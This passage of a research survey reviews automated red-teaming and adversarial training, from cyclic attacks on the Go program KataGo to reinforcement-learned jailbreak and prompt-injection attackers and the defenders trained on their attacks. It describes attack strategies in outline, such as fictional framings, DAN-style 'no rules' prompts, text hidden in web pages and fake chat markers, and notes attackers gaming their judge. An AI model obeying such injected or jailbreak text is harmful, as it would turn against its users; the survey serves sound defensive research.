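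The team tested this further with two attackers that had no access to the defender's intermediate versions. One started from an early attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It learned to build long, complicated rings and leave many of its own stones open to capture, and won 81% of games at 512 visits. The other started from the original cyclic attacker and won 91% at 512 visits, using a different cyclic attack that began with several passes. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work, KataGo's developer agrees that the attack with the complicated rings is still cyclic.

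This makes kinds of attack harder to count. A human would see the attacks on rings as one strategy with minor variations, but some of those variations were different enough that training the defender against one didn't protect it from another. A population can therefore seem repetitive to its designers and still lack variations that the defender needs to train against.

The gift attack came from the same early starting point as the attack with complicated rings. Attackers that began from an established cyclic strategy kept using cyclic strategies, so an attacker's starting point seems to influence what it finds. This supports restarting exploiters, as AlphaStar's league did, though Tseng and colleagues didn't compare starting points in a controlled way.

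The Go experiments don't show that a varied population would fail, because the defender met one new attacker at a time, all from one line of descent. Some attackers were also weak: those in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against defenders using 16 or more visits. Training the attackers took 5,114 V100 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding more efficient ways to train many different attackers, or using a method such as PSRO.

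They also tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board through local patterns. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without further training, and a retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines the two designs. Tseng and colleagues report that this hybrid was more robust than a conventional network of similar size but still vulnerable to cyclic positions.

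### Delay, cost and prevention

Delaying an attack can be useful if the attacker has limited access to the system. Czempin and Gleave point out that a developer can restrict how often outsiders query a system, which limits how quickly they can train against it. Under such a limit, an attack that needs twice as many steps takes twice as long.

In laser tag, using a population increased the training needed for defense far more than the training needed for attack. Attackers needed 15 million steps against players trained in self-play, or 60% of the 25 million steps that each player trained for. Against a population of 80, attackers needed nearly 30 million steps, almost twice as many, but the defense used 2 billion, 81 times as many as in self-play. The attack therefore took only about 1.5% as many steps as the defense. The extra defense training may still be worthwhile for a company protecting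 a valuable system from people with little compute.

In Go, repeated training made some attacks much harder to train. The attacker that built complicated rings used 1,401 days of processor time and won only 4% of games against the nine-round defender at 4,096 visits. The original attacker used 2,223 days and won 97% against the undefended program at the same number of visits. But an attacker that builds on an earlier strategy may need much less compute. The successful attack on the May 2024 version took only 293 more days of training from an existing attacker, less than 1% of the compute used to train that version of KataGo.

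Prevention means that no attacker within the threat model can succeed. The rule against early passing prevented one trick, but none of the trained defenses stopped all the new attacks. A failed attack wouldn't prove prevention, because attackers can improve suddenly. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred days of processor time before it found a strategy that worked against KataGo with a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues therefore treat the compute used by a successful attacker as an upper limit on the defender's robustness, since a better method might find an attack with less compute.

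## Why language-model attackers become repetitive

In Go, attackers that started from a cyclic strategy kept finding cyclic strategies. A single language model can write almost any text, but after it is trained as an attacker, it also tends to repeat the few attacks that work best. A defender that trains on those attacks gets no practice against others.

### Automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. People used to write most of the attacks by hand, which is slow and expensive. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write them instead. The attacker writes a test question, the target model answers it, and a classifier scores how harmful the answer is. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the attacker to raise this score, and the loop repeats.

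In their main experiment, the target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and an attack succeeded if it drew an offensive reply. An untrained attacker, prompted only for a list of questions, wrote 500,000 of them, and 3.7% succeeded. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate to over 40% in the most aggressive setting, but 78% of the questions in that setting contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

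The team expected the attacker to keep repeating whatever worked, so they penalized it for drifting from its starting model. The figures above come from the weakest penalty they tried. With the strongest, the attacker's questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human attackers.

### How rewarding success narrows the attacks

Many recent attackers learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same goal, and each attack $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The algorithm then calculates each attack's advantage,

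$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes attacks with positive advantages more likely and attacks with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose 4 attacks in a group of 16 succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Suppose also that three of the successes came from the six attacks framed as stories, and one from the other ten. The advantages of the six stories add up to +3.46 and those of the other ten to −3.46. The next group will probably contain more stories and fewer attacks of other kinds, even though one of those others exposed a real weakness.

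This reward gives the attacker no incentive to return to varied attacks. If the attacker settles on one approach that always works, every attack in the group earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model helps only if it is strong enough. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

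Here $R$ is the judge's score, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the attacker $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $R$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the best possible attacker uses each attack $x$ in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{s(x)/\beta}$, where $s(x)$ is the attack's success rate. Attacks that succeed equally often keep their original proportions. But with $\beta=0.005$, the ratio of an attack that succeeds 60% of the time to one that succeeds 50% of the time grows by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Actual training stops far short of this optimum, but a penalty that weak won't prevent the attacker from using a slightly better attack almost exclusively.

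### Measuring how much variety remains

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, aimed to reproduce a loss of variety that the developers of the AdvGRPO training method had reported. The measurements rely on an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine distance between two texts is 0 when their lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and grows as the directions diverge.

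Let $d_b(u)$ be the average distance between pairs of attacks that aim at the same target behavior $b$, after $u$ updates to the attacker. Attack diversity retention is

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as the untrained attacker's, and a value of 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread.

Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and rewarded it only for success. The drift penalty had a weight of 0.005. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker was trained twice, and then the defender was trained once to refuse attacks that had worked. For the test, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 target behaviors it had not trained on. Tava scored these against the original defender so that changes in the defender wouldn't affect the comparison. The table shows three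 runs with different random seeds.

| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-attempt success, before and after training | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
| Diversity retention after training | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Retention among attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Successful attacks with a fictional or hypothetical framing, last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

All three attackers became far more successful and lost more than a third of their variety. In two runs, retention rose before it fell, reaching 1.41 in one and 1.66 in the other, so someone running a shorter experiment could have concluded that training makes attackers more varied.

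The type of attack changed as well. None of the untrained attackers' 20 successes used a hypothetical framing. Across the three runs, hypothetical framings made up 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. A program assigned the attack types by similarity to short descriptions, and nobody checked the labels by hand.

Part of the measured decline comes from attacks getting longer. Attacks in two of the runs roughly doubled in length, and longer attacks are closer together on this measure even before training. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the statistical intervals narrower than they should be.

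### The effect of a defender that keeps learning

A defender that learns to block the attacks an attacker uses most might force the attacker to find new ones. Tava (2026) tested this in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* with three versions of the same training. The defender learned alongside the attacker in the first version and stayed frozen in the second. In the third, both learned, but the attacker's learning rate was half as high. Success in the table is the share of all test attacks that worked against the original defender.

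| Training | Retention, iteration 12 | Retention, iteration 24 | Success, iteration 12 | Success, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender learns too | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Defender learns, attacker learns at half rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

Updating the defender greatly delayed the attacker's narrowing, but by iteration 24 the attacker had narrowed almost as much as it had against a frozen defender. The attacker's slower progress against a learning defender doesn't fully explain the delay. Even at points in training where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, retention averaged 0.93 with a learning defender and 0.68 with a frozen one.

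The size of the delay is uncertain because Tava ran each version only once. The first two versions were identical until the defender's first update, after iteration 2, but their retention already differed by then, at 0.915 and 1.074. The run with a learning defender may have been unusually varied at iteration 12, since retention in the earlier study's three runs had fallen to between 0.70 and 0.76 by that point. Each defender update was also small, so heavier defender training might have a different effect.

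The records suggest how the narrowing happens. In all 72 attacker updates of the earlier study, the successful attacks were more similar to one another than the attacks as a whole. In the new runs, an attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded. With a defender that was also learning, one four-word opening spread from at most 16% of attacks in iterations 7 to 11 to at least 83% in the last four iterations. Late in training, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, so a ten-point advantage was apparently enough for one pattern to displace the alternatives.

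Tava does not claim that the reward caused the repetition, because the study neither changed the reward nor measured whether updates made particular attacks more likely. The study also used one judge and one embedding model. The attacker may have learned what this judge counts as a success rather than what gets past the defender.

### Four kinds of variety

Attacks can differ in wording, meaning, strategy or target behavior. In the harmless examples below, an attacker hides text in a web page to make an AI assistant recommend daily exercise.

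| What differs | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Tells the assistant to recommend daily exercise | Tells the assistant to suggest working out every day |
| Meaning | Tells a story about a swimmer who recommends exercise | Tells a story about a gardener who recommends exercise |
| Strategy | Tells a story in which someone recommends exercise | Claims that the user's task is finished and that exercise advice comes next |
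| Target behavior | Tries to get exercise advice into the answer | Tries to make the assistant announce that the user has won a car |

A defender that has learned to ignore the swimmer will probably ignore the gardener too, but it may still accept the false claim about the finished task. Yet He et al. found that attackers could satisfy several existing diversity rewards just by rewording a few strategies.

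Embedding distance combines these kinds of variety, and the target behavior usually affects it most. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between pairs of attacks on a scale where 1 means that their embeddings point in the same direction. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, pairs with the same target and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing only the strategy lowered it to 0.65, while changing only the target lowered it to 0.35. A set of attacks with many targets can therefore look varied even if every attack uses the same strategy. Attack diversity retention avoids this problem by comparing only attacks with the same target, but it may still change only slightly when the strategy changes.

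Attackers can also raise the distance without trying anything new. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that their attackers could do this by adding arbitrary text, so they added a penalty for length. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) reports that the most "diverse" attack it compared cuts a request into fragments of a few characters and sends one per message. The fragments look different from each other, but they all come from the same method.

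Simpler measures can miss narrowing. In Tava's second study, the embedding distance fell by almost half, but a count of repeated phrases would have shown no change because the attacks shared hardly any three-word phrases at the start or the end. Counting strategies can also mislead. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of strategy types became more even while attacks of the same type became more similar.

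### Rewards for varied attacks

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many outputs. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* notes that such bonuses are common in robotics and video games but less common in language-model training. The bonus has a weakness when used to train an attacker, because the attacker can earn it by wording the same strategy in many ways.

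Novelty rewards instead are higher for attacks that differ more from other attacks. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI combined this idea with varied goals. A language model first lists thousands of goals, each with a test for success. One such goal is to make an assistant say that the user has won a car. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal and can see its earlier ones. Every attempt is scored on success and brevity. The first is also scored on how closely it follows an example attack for that goal, and later ones on how much they differ from earlier attempts. The reward is the product of these scores, so the attacker can't make up for neglecting one by doing well on another.

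One version removes the directions that represent goals from each embedding, so that differences in goals don't count as variety. It rewards differences only in what is left, which the team calls style. The table shows results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three training runs for each trained attacker. Higher diversity scores mean greater average distances.

| Attacker | Success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
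|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals and examples | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus reward for differing overall | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, plus reward for differing in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Training for success alone removed nearly all variety. Varied goals and examples restored some of it but lowered success by seven points, and the style reward restored more but lowered success by another ten. Results varied widely between runs, especially for the curiosity reward, whose success rate had a standard deviation of 42 points. Beutel and colleagues add that the curiosity attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their higher diversity score.

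The attackers also mostly did not follow the goals they were given. In the table, an attack succeeded if a general moderation tool flagged the answer. When the team checked whether the answer matched the specific goal, no method succeeded more than 15% of the time. The attackers' results were therefore much less varied than their assigned goals.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports mixed results from rewarding diversity. In one set-up, the reward slightly lowered success on the kinds of attack used in training but raised it on other kinds. In another, which had worked best without the reward, adding it made training collapse.

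Song and colleagues designed CoFiBreak to address two of these problems: attacks that are varied but useless, and attacks that vary only on the surface. Their attacker writes the user's side of a whole conversation and can earn a diversity reward only if the attack scores above an effectiveness threshold. This diversity reward has a coarse part for strategy and a fine part for content.

The coarse part uses a language model to label the strategies in each conversation, and gives higher rewards to strategies that are rare within the group. If a conversation uses a single strategy, its coarse reward is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is that strategy's share among the attacks above the threshold. Suppose there are eight such attacks, of which seven use a story and one uses a translation request. Each story attack gets a reward of $-\ln(7/8)\approx 0.13$, and the translation attack gets $-\ln(1/8)\approx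 2.08$. The fine part removes information about the target from the embeddings, then rewards distance from the other attacks in the group and from a store of earlier ones. This discourages the attacker from reusing the same characters and layout within a strategy.

In a test on 30 target behaviors, the full method succeeded on 66.7% of first attempts, with a diversity score of 0.26. Removing the fine part cut diversity to 0.18. Removing the effectiveness threshold raised diversity to 0.32 but lowered success to 41.3%, so the threshold limits attacks that are varied but ineffective.

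The team also counted the distinct strategies used by their attacker, CoFiBreak, and by the attacker described in *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains without a reward for variety. For the same number of successful attacks on each of three leading models, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies. The count used a list of 397 strategies separate from the one used in training, which makes the result more convincing than a higher score on the trained measure would be.

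The three models also had different weaknesses. GPT-5-mini was most vulnerable to fictional framings, and Claude Opus 4.6 to requests for step-by-step instructions. An attacker that used only one of these strategies could make the model more vulnerable to the other look safer than it is. CoFiBreak's variety has a limit because its coarse reward covers only strategies on a fixed list.

### Archives of attacks

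Another way to keep attacks varied is to store them, much as game-playing systems store past opponents. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) stores prompts in a grid, called an archive, whose cells stand for different combinations of features. The program picks a stored prompt, changes it, and keeps the new version if it does better than the prompt already in the new version's cell. Because prompts compete only within a cell, a very successful story can't displace a less successful translation request, which could happen if the only reward were for success.

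*RainbowPlus* (2025) sorts prompts into a grid by type of harm and style of attack, which keeps variety of target separate from variety of strategy. Each cell can hold several prompts instead of one. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a program that evolves named strategies instead of the text of prompts, which makes the results easier to interpret but leaves fewer attacks to search through.

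An archive preserves only the differences its designers thought to include. If all story attacks share a cell, a second kind of story that works for a different reason competes with the first for that cell. Beutel and colleagues similarly note that Rainbow Teaming requires people to choose the components of diversity.

### What separate attackers add

Training several attackers separately can increase variety without a list of strategies or a measure of novelty. Feng and colleagues found that each attacker trained with their method settled into a fairly narrow style, but that different training runs settled into different styles. When they pooled the attacks of 14 attackers, the average embedding distance between attacks with the same target was 0.38, compared with 0.288 for ActorAttack and 0.466 for X-Teaming, two methods that prompt existing models instead of training an attacker.

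The team gives no figure for a single attacker on this measure, so the size of the gain is unknown. Song and colleagues measured a single SEMA attacker in a similar way on the same set of targets, and it scored 0.122, slightly below ActorAttack's 0.135 and far below X-Teaming's 0.248. The two teams' scores aren't comparable because they used different embedding models and Song's team compared conversations message by message. But one SEMA attacker ranked below ActorAttack and 14 together ranked above it, which suggests that pooling made a real difference.

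The 14 attackers differed in their base models, training targets and message limits as well as their random seeds. Feng and colleagues report that even runs with the same models can arrive at different strategies, but they don't measure how much of the variety comes from seeds alone. The three runs in Tava's first study, which used identical models and settings, ended with different proportions of each strategy, but hypothetical framing became the most common strategy in all three. Attackers with the same design may therefore all use the same attack most often, and giving them different base models or targets is probably a more reliable way to make them differ than changing only their seeds.

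Separate runs also multiply the compute required. In Feng and colleagues' main set-up, one run took about eight hours on eight H100 chips, so 14 runs would take about 900 chip-hours. A single attacker trained with a reward for variety might find as many strategies with less compute.

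## Whether more varied attacks make language models more robust

Developers want varied attacks because a defender trained on them might resist attacks that weren't in its training. Measures of variety and the attacker's success rate can't show whether this happens. The direct test is to train defenders on different collections of attacks and then attack those defenders.

### Successful attackers and weak defenders

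He and colleagues ran this test with two existing prompt injection attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both learn through GRPO. Each attacker trained for 250 steps against an undefended model, on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The team saved every successful attack and trained a fresh copy of the model on each attacker's collection.

Defenders were trained in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the defender to copy what the undefended model did when there was no attack. In reinforcement learning, the defender generates its own actions and is rewarded for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected task.

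The team then tested each defender on 40 cases from AgentDojo, using three attacks that were not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the markers separating messages in a chat. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, make up to about 250 attempts per case. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best. Its last column is for PIPETTE-Red, the team's own attacker.

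| Model | Measure | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Training cases broken | 33.4% | 68.8% | 70.5% |
| | Successful attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| | Best test attack, after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| | Best test attack, after fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Training cases broken | 25.2% | 27.3% | 41.1% |
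| | Successful attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| | Best test attack, after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| | Best test attack, after fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke twice as many training cases as RL-Hammer and supplied two thirds more attacks. Yet after reinforcement learning, attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the defender trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's attacks also produced the weaker defender in both Llama settings, but a slightly stronger one when Qwen3-4B was trained by fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

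With 40 test cases, each case is worth 2.5 percentage points, so three of these four differences amount to only one or two cases. The evidence against PISmith comes almost entirely from the remaining setting, where the best attack succeeded in 19 cases against the defender trained on PISmith's attacks and 11 against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. In that setting, the PISmith-trained defender also kept more of its ordinary ability, completing 60.8% of AgentDojo tasks when not under attack, compared with 54.6% for the RL-Hammer-trained defender and 61.9% for the undefended model. The RL-Hammer-trained defender may therefore be more robust partly because it is more cautious. The experiment shows that a more successful attacker doesn't always produce a better defender, but not that it usually produces a worse one.

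He and colleagues suspect that PISmith's extra successes came from using the same few strategies on more tasks. They cite two earlier jailbreak studies, *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming and Safety Tuning* (2025) and *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), as evidence that robustness to new attacks depends on the variety of the training attacks as well as their number. These findings may not fully carry over to prompt injection, because a defender can stop a jailbreak by refusing, but under prompt injection it has to ignore one instruction and still use the text around it.

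### A reward for new strategies

PIPETTE-Red earns an extra reward when an attack succeeds through a strategy that its earlier attacks don't explain. The reward adapts a technique from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* and works as follows:

1. After each success, a small language model describes how the attack redirected the assistant, leaving out details such as email addresses.
2. An embedding model turns the descriptions into vectors. Every 25 training steps, a program computes a dictionary of 32 vectors, chosen so that a combination of a few of them approximates each description.
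3. For each new attack, the program finds the dictionary entries that best reconstruct its description. A larger language model then grades how fully those entries explain the attack, on a scale $E$ from 0 to 1.
4. The attacker receives the reward $s(1-E)$, where $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed.

A reworded version of a known strategy has an $E$ near 1, so it gets almost no reward. Strange text that doesn't work gets no reward, because $s$ is 0. The dictionary keeps its old material when the program rebuilds it, so the attacker can't be rewarded again for returning to an abandoned strategy.

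Defenders trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks were the most robust in all four settings. Its attacks also had more in common with the attacks the team held back. A dictionary built from RL-Hammer's successes explained ChatInject attacks with an average score of about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, while one built from PIPETTE-Red's successes scored about 0.60 and 0.77. The defenders' results are better evidence than these scores, because the score closely resembles the one PIPETTE-Red trained on and the team didn't check the grader against human labels.

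The attackers differed in more than the strategy reward. PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks, but that probably doesn't explain the result. On Llama it collected only 18% more than PISmith, yet the best test attack's success rate fell from 27.5% to 10.0% after reinforcement learning. The choice of tasks is harder to rule out. At each step, PIPETTE-Red wrote six attacks for each of 12 cases, while the other two wrote 16 or 32 for each of four cases. Over 250 steps, it worked on each training case about 5.4 times on average, compared with about 1.8 times for the others. Its attacks may therefore have covered more tasks as well as more strategies. Training the same attacker without the strategy reward would separate these effects, but the team's ablations vary only how the defender trains.

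Those ablations concern PIPETTE-Blue, the team's method for training the defender. The defender learns to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether the planned action serves the user's task. A second addition gives a higher reward to individual words that the model would be more likely to write when told to ignore the injection than when told to obey it. All three trained versions of Qwen3-4B in the table learned from PIPETTE-Red's attacks.

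| Defender training | ChatInject success | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the checks and the word-level reward | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on these attacks accounts for nearly all of the drop in attack success. The new defender training mostly improves task completion, though it may help more against search-based attacks than against ChatInject, which is a fixed attack. On Llama, the best test attack succeeded in 10.0% of cases after ordinary reinforcement learning, while neither search-based attack succeeded in more than 2.5% of cases against the complete method.

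On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the complete method cut the genetic search's success from 70.0% to 5.0%, while another trained defense, SecOPD, cut it to 30.0%. Under the TAP search, PIPETTE's defender completed 87.5% of users' tasks, compared with 97.5% for the undefended model. Both searches used small attacker models with 4 billion parameters, so stronger attackers might succeed in more cases.

PIPETTE runs only one round, training the attacker against the original model and never against the hardened one. He et al. point out that a second round might be hard to start because the new attacker would rarely succeed.

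### Testing each defender on the other methods' attacks

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, trained defenders on jailbreaks from several methods and tested each defender on all the methods. Their own attacker is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each attack $y$ with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{R(y)}{Z}.$$

An attack that scores 0.6 should then appear only 1.2 times as often as one that scores 0.5, whereas an attacker that maximizes its reward tends to drop the second one. The difficulty is $Z$, the sum of the rewards of every possible attack, which is hard to estimate. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models* used an earlier GFlowNet that had to estimate it. Kwon and colleagues instead compare attacks in pairs, so that $Z$ cancels:

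$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\log\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}.$$

They also ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may be noise, and give no reward to gibberish.

The target was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For each method, the team fine-tuned a copy to answer that method's attacks with a fixed refusal. Each row of the table shows how often one method's attacks succeeded against the original model and against each defended copy. The second column shows the number of groups of similar successful attacks among 1,024 attempts on the original.

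| Attack method | Distinct successes | Original model | Trained on GFlowNet | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Trained on Rainbow Teaming | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 18 | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 92.6% | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

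The copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks kept every method's success rate below 1%, and Stable-GFlowNet was the most successful attacker against every defended copy. Stable-GFlowNet also produced the most distinct attacks, which fits the idea that variety helps.

The other columns fit this pattern less well. Jailbreak-R1 produced four times as many distinct successes as the older GFlowNet, yet training on its attacks protected much less against Stable-GFlowNet. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded 56.3% of the time, compared with 22.5% after training on the older GFlowNet's attacks. The two GFlowNets trained against the same target, so their attacks probably resemble each other, whereas the team used Jailbreak-R1 off the shelf and didn't retrain it for this target. Similarity between the training attacks and the ones a defender later meets may matter as much as variety.

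The test apparently used existing attackers without retraining them against the defended copies. The main results also leave out how often the defended copies refuse harmless requests. Fine-tuning on a single refusal could easily increase such refusals.

### Attackers that adapt to the defender

All of these defenders trained on attacks collected beforehand. In co-training, the attacker keeps learning against the current defender, so both the type and the strength of the attacks change.

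*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender answers it without seeing the attacker's reasoning, and a separate model judges the result. The attacker also scores when the defender refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

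Liu and colleagues prove that in an idealized zero-sum version of this game, a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe answer to every prompt. They assume that a refusal scores zero and a harmful answer scores less. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. If some prompt led to a harmful answer, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, but at an equilibrium neither player can gain by switching. The theorem doesn't cover whether training reaches an equilibrium.

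The team compared self-play with training the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, on a fixed set of attacks. The first three columns of numbers show how often attacks from collections of jailbreaks succeeded. DAN ("do anything now") is a family of prompts that tell a model it has no rules. The next column shows how often the model answered harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, and the last shows its win rate against GPT-4o on a test of general helpfulness.

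| Training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | DAN | Harmless requests answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 16.9% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 5.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 12.2% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and ordinary conversations | 37.2% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

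Self-play led to lower attack success in most comparisons, but also to slightly more refusals. Adding ordinary conversations to the training restored the model's helpfulness but removed some of the robustness. On DAN, it removed all of self-play's advantage.

The comparison changes both how the attacker adapts and how varied its attacks are. During self-play, no single tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks, while an attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic for 86.3% of them. The defender in self-play may have benefited from attacks aimed at its current weaknesses, or just from more kinds of attack. It also trained more. Without the conversations, self-play used 50% more training samples and took 44% to 48% longer.

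Liu and colleagues also tested their defenders against adaptive attacks, but here compared them only with the original models. On the 14-billion-parameter model, training reduced the success rate of a search called PAIR from 21.8% to 10.8%. It reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a conversation, only from 76% to 66%, and on the 7-billion-parameter model from 88% to 80%. The self-play game consists of one message and one reply, so the defenders were not trained on longer attacks.

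Comparing a trained model with the original can also make gains from ordinary practice look like the effect of the attacker. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a small web-browsing agent in two stages, inside a model that predicts how web pages respond. The first stage had no attacks, and a second network proposed tasks that the agent could solve about half the time. In the second stage, an adversary planted one false notice in a page during each task. It was rewarded only when the notice turned a successful run into a failure, not for mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

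Over both stages, the agent's task completion rate under attack by three versions of this adversary rose from 48.1% to 57.5%. It averaged 54.3% after the first stage, so about two thirds of the gain came before the agent trained against any adversary. The adversarial stage alone could also produce nearly all of the gain. An agent that skipped the first stage finished only 0.4 points lower under attack, though it finished 4.7 points lower on tasks without an attack. Against Kimi-K3, a frontier model not used in training, completion rose from 23.0% to 30.7%.

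### Stronger attackers

AdvGRPO, the co-training method whose loss of variety Tava tried to reproduce, allows a rough comparison of attacker strength. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the defender Qwen2.5-7B once against an attacker of the same size and once against one twice as large. They compared the results with those of Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, a method that trains two separate models by showing each better and worse responses. The last two columns show how often the defender answered harmless requests from two benchmarks.

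| Method | Attacker | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 85.9% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 7B | 41.1% | 36.6% | 16.8% | 82.8% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame | 7B | 8.5% | 10.3% | 4.7% | 81.2% | 94.4% |
| AdvGRPO | 7B | 31.7% | 25.7% | 8.1% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO | 14B | 21.2% | 24.0% | 4.7% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

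With the larger attacker, the attack success rate fell by a third (10.5 points) on WildJailbreak but changed by only 1.7 points on DAN. Across three repeat runs of the full method, the standard deviation was 5.4 points on WildJailbreak and 5.8 on DAN, so the change on DAN could easily be chance. The change on WildJailbreak is more convincing but not certain. The larger attacker also made the defender refuse more harmless requests.

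Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the weak result on DAN is due to the narrow range of attacks their attackers produced. They didn't test this by training a defender against more varied attacks, but they tried two ways of making the attacker's word choice less predictable. One slightly increased variety and was hard to tune, and the other left the most common strategy in place.

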